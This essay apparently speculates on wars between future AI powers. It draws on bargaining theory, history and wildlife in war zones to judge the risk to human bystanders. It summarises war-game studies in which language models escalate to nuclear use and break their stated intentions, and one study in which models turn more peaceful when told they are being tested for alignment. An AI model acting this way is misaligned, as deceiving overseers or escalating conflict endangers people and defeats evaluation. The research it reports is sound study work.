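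South would promise North more to avoid this. If North received 55 units over the ten years and South 45, both would do better than by fighting today. But after the first year, South could expect 57.6 units from war and only 45 from keeping its promise. North can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise.

A slower shift needn't cause war. If North's chance of winning fell only to 56 per cent, South could give North all of the first year's output, and North could then count on at least 50.3 units in total.

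Of Fearon's three causes, shifts in power seem the most likely to be worse for AIs than for states. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of an attack meant to prevent such a shift. Power usually shifts slowly between states. Germany's economy took about forty years after unification in 1871 to catch up with Britain's. But an AI half the size of its rival could catch up in two months if it doubled in size every month and its rival doubled every two. Goldstein adds that AIs may gain new abilities suddenly as developers train them with more computing power, and may speed up their own improvement.

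Some deals themselves change the balance of power. Israel and Syria have struggled to agree on who should have the Golan Heights, partly because whoever holds the high ground can threaten the other from it. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to have similar trouble agreeing on an off-switch or on whether AIs may improve themselves. Among AIs the problem could be more general, since energy and chips make their owner stronger. If North gave South some chips in exchange for peace, South could use them to demand more.

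AIs may have better ways to keep promises than humans do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect mutual inspection and jointly built AIs to let them agree to ignore human property. If so, the same methods might let them agree not to fight. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also suggests that AIs might merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

States already allow some inspection of each other's weapons. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at one in Utah. An AI could go further and hand over its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Assadi doubts that this would help much, noting that humans can scan one another's brains too. That seems too pessimistic, because North could use South's weights to run a copy of South through thousands of staged disputes, which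 nobody can do with a brain scan. But North would also need to know that these weights really controlled South's forces, and that South would not replace them next month.

Assadi calls a jointly built enforcer a "treaty bot". Besides the risk of a back door, he points out that a less sophisticated party might be unable to design or inspect such a bot. Its strength is also a problem, because an enforcer that could defeat every party to the treaty might take over, while a weak one couldn't punish anybody.

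A weak enforcer could still hold a deposit. South would gain 12.6 units (57.6 minus 45) by breaking its promise to North, so it would keep the promise if breaking it meant losing a deposit worth more than that. European kings sometimes used their children as deposits. In 1526 Francis I of France, a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, signed a treaty and left two of his sons as hostages in exchange for his release. He renounced the treaty within months. The boys spent four years in Spain, and France paid two million gold crowns to get them back. An AI's deposit would have to be worth more than the AI could gain by breaking its promise, and be kept where the AI couldn't seize it.

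Two AIs that fused could not fight each other because they would no longer be separate powers. If all the AIs fused, or built an enforcer that none could resist, the result would be a singleton, so the methods that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would replace a multipolar order if they worked perfectly. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans but still imperfectly, so they would have to predict each other's behaviour partly from the past. If he is right, a multipolar order could last, but its members could never rule out war.

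### Striking first

Speed is most dangerous when it favours whoever attacks first. Suppose North and South are equally strong, but whichever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the 100 units at stake, each can expect 56 units from a surprise attack, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both. The same is true whenever the first to strike wins more than 62.5 per cent of the time. An attack that disabled a rival's computers within seconds might give such an advantage. AIs could reduce this advantage by keeping copies of themselves and their weapons in many places.

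Goldstein worries that AIs will decide so quickly that humans will make mistakes trying to keep up. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that today's AI could already speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

AIs might have more time than humans to check whether an attack is real, at least with slow weapons. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide that it was a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which would give an AI plenty of time to check. It would not have that time if the attack came through its software.

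### Things that can't be shared

Indivisible goods should cause fewer wars among AIs than the other two problems. Energy, metal and chips are easy to divide, and an AI that gives up something indivisible can accept something else in return. North and South could also draw lots for the orbit. If North had a 60 per cent chance of winning the draw, it could expect 60 units and South 40, compared with 48 and 32 from war. The loser might refuse to accept the result, but that is a problem of trust, as the political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006.

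Some AIs would still be hard to satisfy with only part of what they wanted. For example, an AI that wanted a particular rival never to exist again would gain nothing from a deal that left half of the rival's copies running.

### Peace at the top, war below

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in proxy wars without openly fighting each other. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew against Americans in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew this and kept quiet, partly because they feared public pressure to widen the war. The United States also chose not to bomb air bases in China.

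Such restraint depends on limits that both sides recognise. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the examples of borders, coastlines and the difference between nuclear and other weapons. In his model, each side gets 0.4 if both keep a war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

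Goldstein fears that humans and AIs would share few limits on fighting, because AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare in return. Two AIs would share more, since both might own chip factories, power stations and backups that they could agree not to attack. They would have less reason to agree to spare things that only humans need.

The Cold War does not show that such limits are easy to keep. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that great powers can avoid war even under strong pressure to escalate, as long as they de-escalate often enough. It judges that AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk of great-power war through proxy conflicts, for example if an autonomous weapon hits a great power's forces by mistake. It also notes that AI may help manage crises, and that a power that can deny its part in a proxy war may find it easier to back down.

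Even if crises rarely led to war, the risk would add up over time. If AI powers had 20 crises a year and one in a thousand led to all-out war, the chance of at least one such war within 50 years would be about 63 per cent.

A stable order can survive sabotage, border raids, proxy wars and even the conquest of a weak member. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the whole of Poland, and Europe still had several great powers afterwards. But repeated conquest can end an order. Suppose five AIs share all resources equally, with 20 units each. One conquers another without losing anything and keeps 80 per cent of the victim's resources. The conqueror then has 36 units against 60 for the other three combined. If it conquers a second AI in the same way, it has 52 against 40 for the remaining two, and may be able to defeat them both.

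The others would therefore have good reason to unite against the conqueror early. A war to stop the conqueror would preserve the order, but it could be enormous. The wars in which European coalitions stopped Napoleon killed millions of people. An all-out war could also end the order without a conqueror if it destroyed nearly all of the powers.

### What language models do in war games

Nobody has seen AI powers fight, but researchers have had language models play national leaders. In one early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

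*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied 21 simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each turn, both players announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which are far more destructive.

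| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic threats | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Claude usually did what it said it would when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

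GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use every time. The deadline put it in a position like North's before its power declines, since a player that expects to lose later has less reason to wait. But in at least one scenario, the models were told that their opportunity might not come again, so their reasoning about closing windows of opportunity partly repeated their instructions.

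Identical weights don't guarantee peace between AIs. When two copies of Claude played each other, they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. In these games, though, the copies had opposing roles and couldn't inspect each other's reasoning or sign an enforceable treaty.

A LessWrong post titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises how the game handled accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, as Payne also reports. The post adds that the game rewarded aggression, because the side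 that took the more extreme action gained territory and a player about to lose had little to fear from nuclear war.

The 95 per cent figure also sounds more alarming than it should. According to the post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Games averaged about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one.

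In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That matters less when the question is how AIs would behave. Their more relevant objection is that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Future AIs that learned mainly from their dealings with each other might behave differently.

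League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and conclude that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games are useful for finding faults in AI agents, but shouldn't inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit.

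Models seem much less warlike when they answer separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose what a country should do in 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, so a rival would find it hard to predict such an AI from a single test.

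Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how aggressively AIs act. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about a crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when primed to think about coercion, and much less when the framing stressed norms. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which launching nuclear weapons always won and the enemy couldn't retaliate. Some recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

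In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model became less willing. AIs that tested copies of one another before signing a treaty might be similarly misled, because a copy that recognised the test could behave more peacefully than the original would in a real dispute.

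## What do animals and neutral countries in wartime suggest about humans?

If AIs went to war, most humans might have no part in it. People often compare humans in this situation to animals caught in human wars. An elephant in Mozambique is neither army's enemy in a civil war, but it may still step on a mine. Ecologists have found that most wars have been bad for animals, although soldiers who are busy fighting each other might have less time to bother them.

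### War in Africa's parks

The ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle published the first large test in *Nature* in 2018. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for counts of large plant-eating mammals in at least two different years between 1946 and 2010. He used these counts to calculate how fast each population had grown or shrunk, and conflict databases to find how often wars had overlapped with each park. The data covered 253 populations of 36 species, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries.

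Animal populations were stable in peacetime. One year of conflict every 20 to 50 years was enough to push them into decline, and almost all populations shrank where conflict was most frequent. The frequency of conflict predicted decline better than anything else Daskin and Pringle tested, including drought, mining and corruption. The number of people who died in the fighting made no detectable difference.

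That last result suggests that stray bullets and mines did little of the harm, because otherwise bloodier wars would have been worse for the animals. Daskin and Pringle think that wars hurt animals mostly by weakening the institutions that protect them. Countries with frequent wars may differ from peaceful ones in other ways, though Daskin and Pringle checked several of the obvious ones.

Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique was one of the worst cases. Soldiers and rebels fought in and around it during the civil war of 1977 to 1992. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compared aerial counts from before and after the war. The combined weight of nine large plant-eating species had fallen by 96 per cent. By 2018 it had recovered to about 95 per cent of its pre-war level, but waterbuck,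 a kind of antelope, now made up almost three-quarters of the total weight. Elephants, hippos and buffalo had made up 89 per cent before the war, and their share was now 23 per cent.

Ecologists reasonably count this as a recovery. If humanity lost 96 per cent of its people, about 330 million would be left. The total weight of Gorongosa's animals grew by about 15 per cent a year, but the world's human population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the same recovery would take about 160 years.

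The animals also had help from an American foundation and the Mozambican government, which worked from 2004 to stop illegal hunting in the park. In Angola's Quiçama region, mammal numbers fell by 77 per cent during the civil war and stayed low afterwards, according to *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*. People there kept their guns, and nobody enforced the hunting laws. Humans who survived an AI war might likewise need a powerful AI that wanted them to recover.

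### How do wars kill animals?

*War and wildlife* (Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 144 case studies and found 24 routes by which war affects animals. Ten come directly from military activity, such as laying mines, spraying forests with defoliants or hunting to feed troops. The others come from changes in institutions, the economy and where people live. About half of the case studies mentioned weaker law enforcement, far more than any other route. Harmful routes appeared in 94 per cent of the studies and helpful ones in 33 per cent. These figures count what researchers mentioned, often on thin evidence, so they don't measure how likely a war is to harm animals.

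Much of the harm to animals was deliberate. A soldier who shoots a buffalo for dinner means to kill it, even though the buffalo has nothing to do with the war. This weakens the comparison with humans, because AIs would have no reason to eat humans or sell their body parts.

But animals that few people wanted to eat disappeared too. *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) explains that an area with 1,000 kilograms of prey generally supports only about 15 kilograms of predators. Gorongosa's large plant-eaters survived the war in small numbers, but several top predators vanished from the park. Predators in war zones lose their prey and die in snares that people set for other animals. Humans among AIs would be more like the predators than the buffalo, because AIs at war wouldn't want human bodies but might well want the gas, electricity and lorries that keep humans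 fed.

Being valuable to somebody can also be dangerous. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, charcoal producers controlled by militias killed mountain gorillas to undermine Virunga National Park. In 2007, Congolese rebels threatened to kill more gorillas if officials retaliated against their advance. The threat made sense only because other people cared about gorillas. If some AIs cared about humans and others didn't, an uncaring AI could threaten a city to get concessions from a rival that cared.

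### When does war help animals?

The best-known case is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, a strip 250 kilometres long and about 4 wide that almost nobody has been allowed to enter since 1953. The zone and its surroundings cover less than 10 per cent of South Korea's land but contain 38 per cent of its endangered species, according to The Guardian's *‘Landmines have become the greatest protectors’* (2025). Google Arts & Culture's *Animals Living in the DMZ* puts the number of species there at 6,168. Kim Seung-ho, who has studied the area for two decades, told The Guardian that the landmines do more for conservation than anyone. He worries that a peace agreement would bring development.

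Fish in the North Sea benefited from the Second World War because there was less fishing. British steam trawlers, which had dominated the fishery, did 97 per cent less fishing in 1941 than in 1938. *An unintended experiment in fisheries science* (Beare, Hölker and colleagues) examined catches by research ships in one area off Scotland. An hour's trawling caught 4 kilograms of cod in 1939 and 36 in 1945. The haddock catch rose from 11 kilograms to 59. Older fish increased the most because they had survived for several years without trawlers. Plaice had benefited in much the same way during the First World War.

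When fishing resumed, the stocks fell again. *World War II and the “Great Acceleration” of North Atlantic Fisheries* (2012) adds that some boats had kept fishing throughout the war and that wartime technology helped fisheries expand quickly afterwards.

These cases differ from Africa's parks mainly in what people had been doing before the war. The cod gained because the trawlers that had been catching them stopped, while the elephants suffered because the rangers who had been guarding them left. Zimbabwe's elephants were an exception because, as with the cod, war apparently stopped the people who had been killing them. Their numbers grew during the war of the 1970s, when the bush seems to have become too dangerous even for poachers.

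Peace can be worse than war for some animals. Armed groups in Colombia made people leave up to 30 per cent of the forest standing, partly so that the groups could hide in it. After the government made peace with the largest group, fires in parks that rebels had controlled rose by 600 per cent in a year. Even so, Colombia lost forest overall during the war, because people cleared land elsewhere.

The effect of an AI war on humans would similarly depend on how AIs had treated them in peacetime. If AIs had been protecting human property and keeping the water running, a war would probably interrupt both. If AI industry had been covering farmland and heating the air, a war that wrecked factories might bring some relief to the humans who survived the fighting.

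### Could humans have a refuge?

Animals in these refuges benefited because people left, often unwillingly. Mongabay's *Involuntary parks* (2026) describes several more such refuges. Wolves roam the evacuated land around the Chornobyl nuclear plant, and millions of unexploded shells keep people out of 17,000 hectares near Verdun in France. The Soviet Union forced more than 17,000 Japanese residents off the southern Kuril Islands, where bears and sea otters now live in nature reserves.

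A refuge for humans would need a danger that keeps out machines but not people. Radiation wouldn't work, since it harms both. It disabled some of the robots that Soviet engineers sent to clear Chornobyl's roof, and the authorities then sent men. Wildlife is also an imperfect comparison, because a wolf population can grow even if many wolves die early of cancer, while people care about each human death. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics, comes closer because it doesn't directly hurt the human body, but it would also stop the water pumps that people need.

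Two AIs could instead agree to keep their machines out of a border zone. People live in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, where fewer than 200 residents of Daeseong-dong, a village on the southern side, farm under curfew and armed guard. But even if a strip that size were all cropland, it could feed only about 500,000 people at today's average of a fifth of a hectare each. The two AIs might also fight over the strip one day.

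### Weapons that reach bystanders

African militias fought mainly with guns, which kill one elephant at a time. AIs might instead use weapons that spread, or attack targets that millions of people depend on.

Power grids are an obvious target because AIs run on electricity. In 1991, American-led bombing knocked out most of Iraq's power supply, which stopped water pumps and sewage works. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that about 3,500 civilians died from the direct effects of the war and about 111,000 Iraqis from its later effects on health. Sanctions contributed to the later deaths, and later research suggests that fewer children died than people thought at the time. Still, the damage to infrastructure probably killed far more civilians than the bombs did directly.

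A blackout is much less deadly if somebody outside it sends help. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for most of a year, and researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated about 3,000 extra deaths, or roughly one person in 1,100. The rest of the United States sent fuel, food and generators. If a war between AIs covered the planet, perhaps nobody could send help. World grain stocks would last about four months, and less in countries that hold little grain.

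Software attacks can spread to places the attacker did not intend. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, disrupted American hospitals and reached companies in Russia. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. AIs would have good reason to build more selective weapons, since a program that attacked any computer could also infect the ones they run on. But they would have less reason to worry about the spread of a program that disabled only the kinds of pumps and tractors that humans use.

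Pathogens can't infect machines. Human governments have had some reason to avoid contagious weapons, which might kill their own people. An AI that didn't care about humans would have no such reason, but it would gain nothing from releasing a plague unless its rival needed human workers or cared about human lives. The danger is therefore greatest in the early years, when AIs still rely on people to repair power stations. Later, humans might be protected from this kind of attack because neither side would have any use for them.

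The length and frequency of wars would matter too. Cod benefited when trawling stopped for six years, but a war that left people without fertiliser for that long would starve billions. Shorter wars could also do lasting damage if they kept happening. If humanity grew by 1 per cent a year and AIs fought a major war every 30 years, the population would grow by about 35 per cent between wars. The population would shrink in the long run if each war killed more than about 26 per cent of people. The United Nations expects world population to stop growing later this century, and after that any repeated loss would add up.

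### Famine far from the fighting

A nuclear war could starve people in countries that had nothing to do with it. Burning cities would send up soot, which could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. The 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, is good evidence that distant events can do this on a smaller scale. Crops failed the next year in western Europe and New England.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. The smaller wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies.

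| Weapons used | Soot | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 small | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 large | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 large | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The small weapons are about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and the large ones are almost seven times as powerful. In every row, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions. India and Pakistan together have about 1.7 billion people, so even if all of them died in the third row's scenario, about half a billion people would starve in other countries.

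These figures are for a world in which countries stop trading food and adapt only a little. Researchers also disagree about the amount of soot. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, with little effect on the climate. If that team is right, the first row is far too high.

A war between AIs might produce less soot than a war between human armies, because a data centre in a desert contains much less to burn than a city. AIs that ran on solar power would also have a selfish reason not to darken the sky, since they would lose energy. Nuclear-powered AIs would lack that reason, and might even want to darken the sky over a solar-powered rival.

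### Countries between rivals

Humans might still govern some territory, and that territory might lie between two AI powers. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied countries in this position in *State Death* (2007). She counted a state as dead when it lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the roughly 200 states in her data died between 1816 and 2000, most of them by force. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die.

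Fazal's explanation is a commitment problem. Each rival might be happy to leave the country in the middle alone, but neither can trust the other to do so. Suppose that the country is worth 10 units to either rival and costs 12 to conquer, so that neither wants it for its own sake. But if one rival takes it, the other loses 20 because its border is now exposed. If *q* is the chance that the other side will invade, it pays to invade first when

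10 − 12 > −20*q*,

which means when *q* is above 10 per cent. A small amount of distrust is therefore enough to destroy a country that nobody wants.

Fazal notes that violent state death has become rare since 1945, and gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported. AIs that united against a conqueror might uphold a similar norm, but they would do so out of fear of rivals rather than concern for the humans caught between them.

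People can also survive the end of their state. When three empires divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795, most Poles lived on as their subjects. After Germany and the Soviet Union divided the country again in 1939, about a sixth of its people died, many because Germany set out to murder them. The outcomes differed mostly because the conquerors had different plans for the population.

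Iran is closer to the bystander's case. It declared itself neutral in 1914, but Russian, Ottoman and British troops fought there. Although none of the armies had come to starve Iranians, they took grain and pack animals in a country that was already short of food, and a drought made the shortage worse. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1917 to 1919 range from several hundred thousand to several million.

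Laos suffered in the Vietnam War because a supply road ran through it. In 1962, 14 governments, including those of the United States and North Vietnam, promised to respect its neutrality. But North Vietnam kept moving soldiers and supplies through the east of the country, and American aircraft dropped more than two million tonnes of bombs on Laos over the next decade. Unexploded bombs have killed or injured around 20,000 people since the war ended. Humans who lived beside a power line or data cable that an AI army relied on would be in a similar position, even if they were neutral.

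Switzerland stayed out of both world wars, although it bordered both Germany and Italy. In the second war, it traded with Germany and prepared to blow up the Alpine rail tunnels if Germany invaded. Its neighbours wanted the tunnels, and Switzerland could destroy them before they were captured. Humans might find it hard to keep similar leverage over AIs that could build their own version of whatever humans controlled.

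### What can humans do that elephants can't?

Humans can negotiate. In the First World War, Herbert Hoover, a mining engineer who later became US president, persuaded Britain and Germany to let food ships through to occupied Belgium and northern France. His organisation fed more than nine million people. Britain feared the food would help the German army, and Germany refused to feed the Belgians itself. Both agreed largely because they cared about US opinion, since the United States was powerful and still neutral. A similar deal among AIs might work if a powerful AI outside the war cared about humans, or wanted something humans could offer.

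People can also shelter. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, a ship from New Zealand carried the disease to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, turned ships away or quarantined them and had no deaths. Switzerland has places in bomb shelters for almost all its residents. But most shelters protect people for days or weeks, and a nuclear famine could last for years. A tonne of wheat costs around $250 and would feed one person for more than four years, so a village or a rich family could prepare for such a famine quite cheaply. Storing a tonne for every person in the world would take nearly three years of global grain harvests.

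Taking a side is riskier than staying neutral. In the 1960s the CIA recruited tens of thousands of Hmong, a people from the mountains of Laos, to fight communist forces. When the United States withdrew, it evacuated only a few thousand of them. The new government persecuted those it saw as collaborators, and more than 100,000 Hmong fled the country. Unlike elephants, humans could choose a side in a conflict between AIs. They could choose more carefully than the Hmong did, but they would find it hard to judge which AI would win or whether it would still help them afterwards.

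Unlike most animals in Africa's parks, humans live close to the targets. Loudoun County in Virginia has around 200 data centres and more than 400,000 residents, many of whom live within sight of one. In a war between AIs, those data centres would be among the first things worth attacking. Building new data centres away from towns, and giving the towns their own power and water supplies, would protect people from some attacks even if the AIs had no interest in sparing them.
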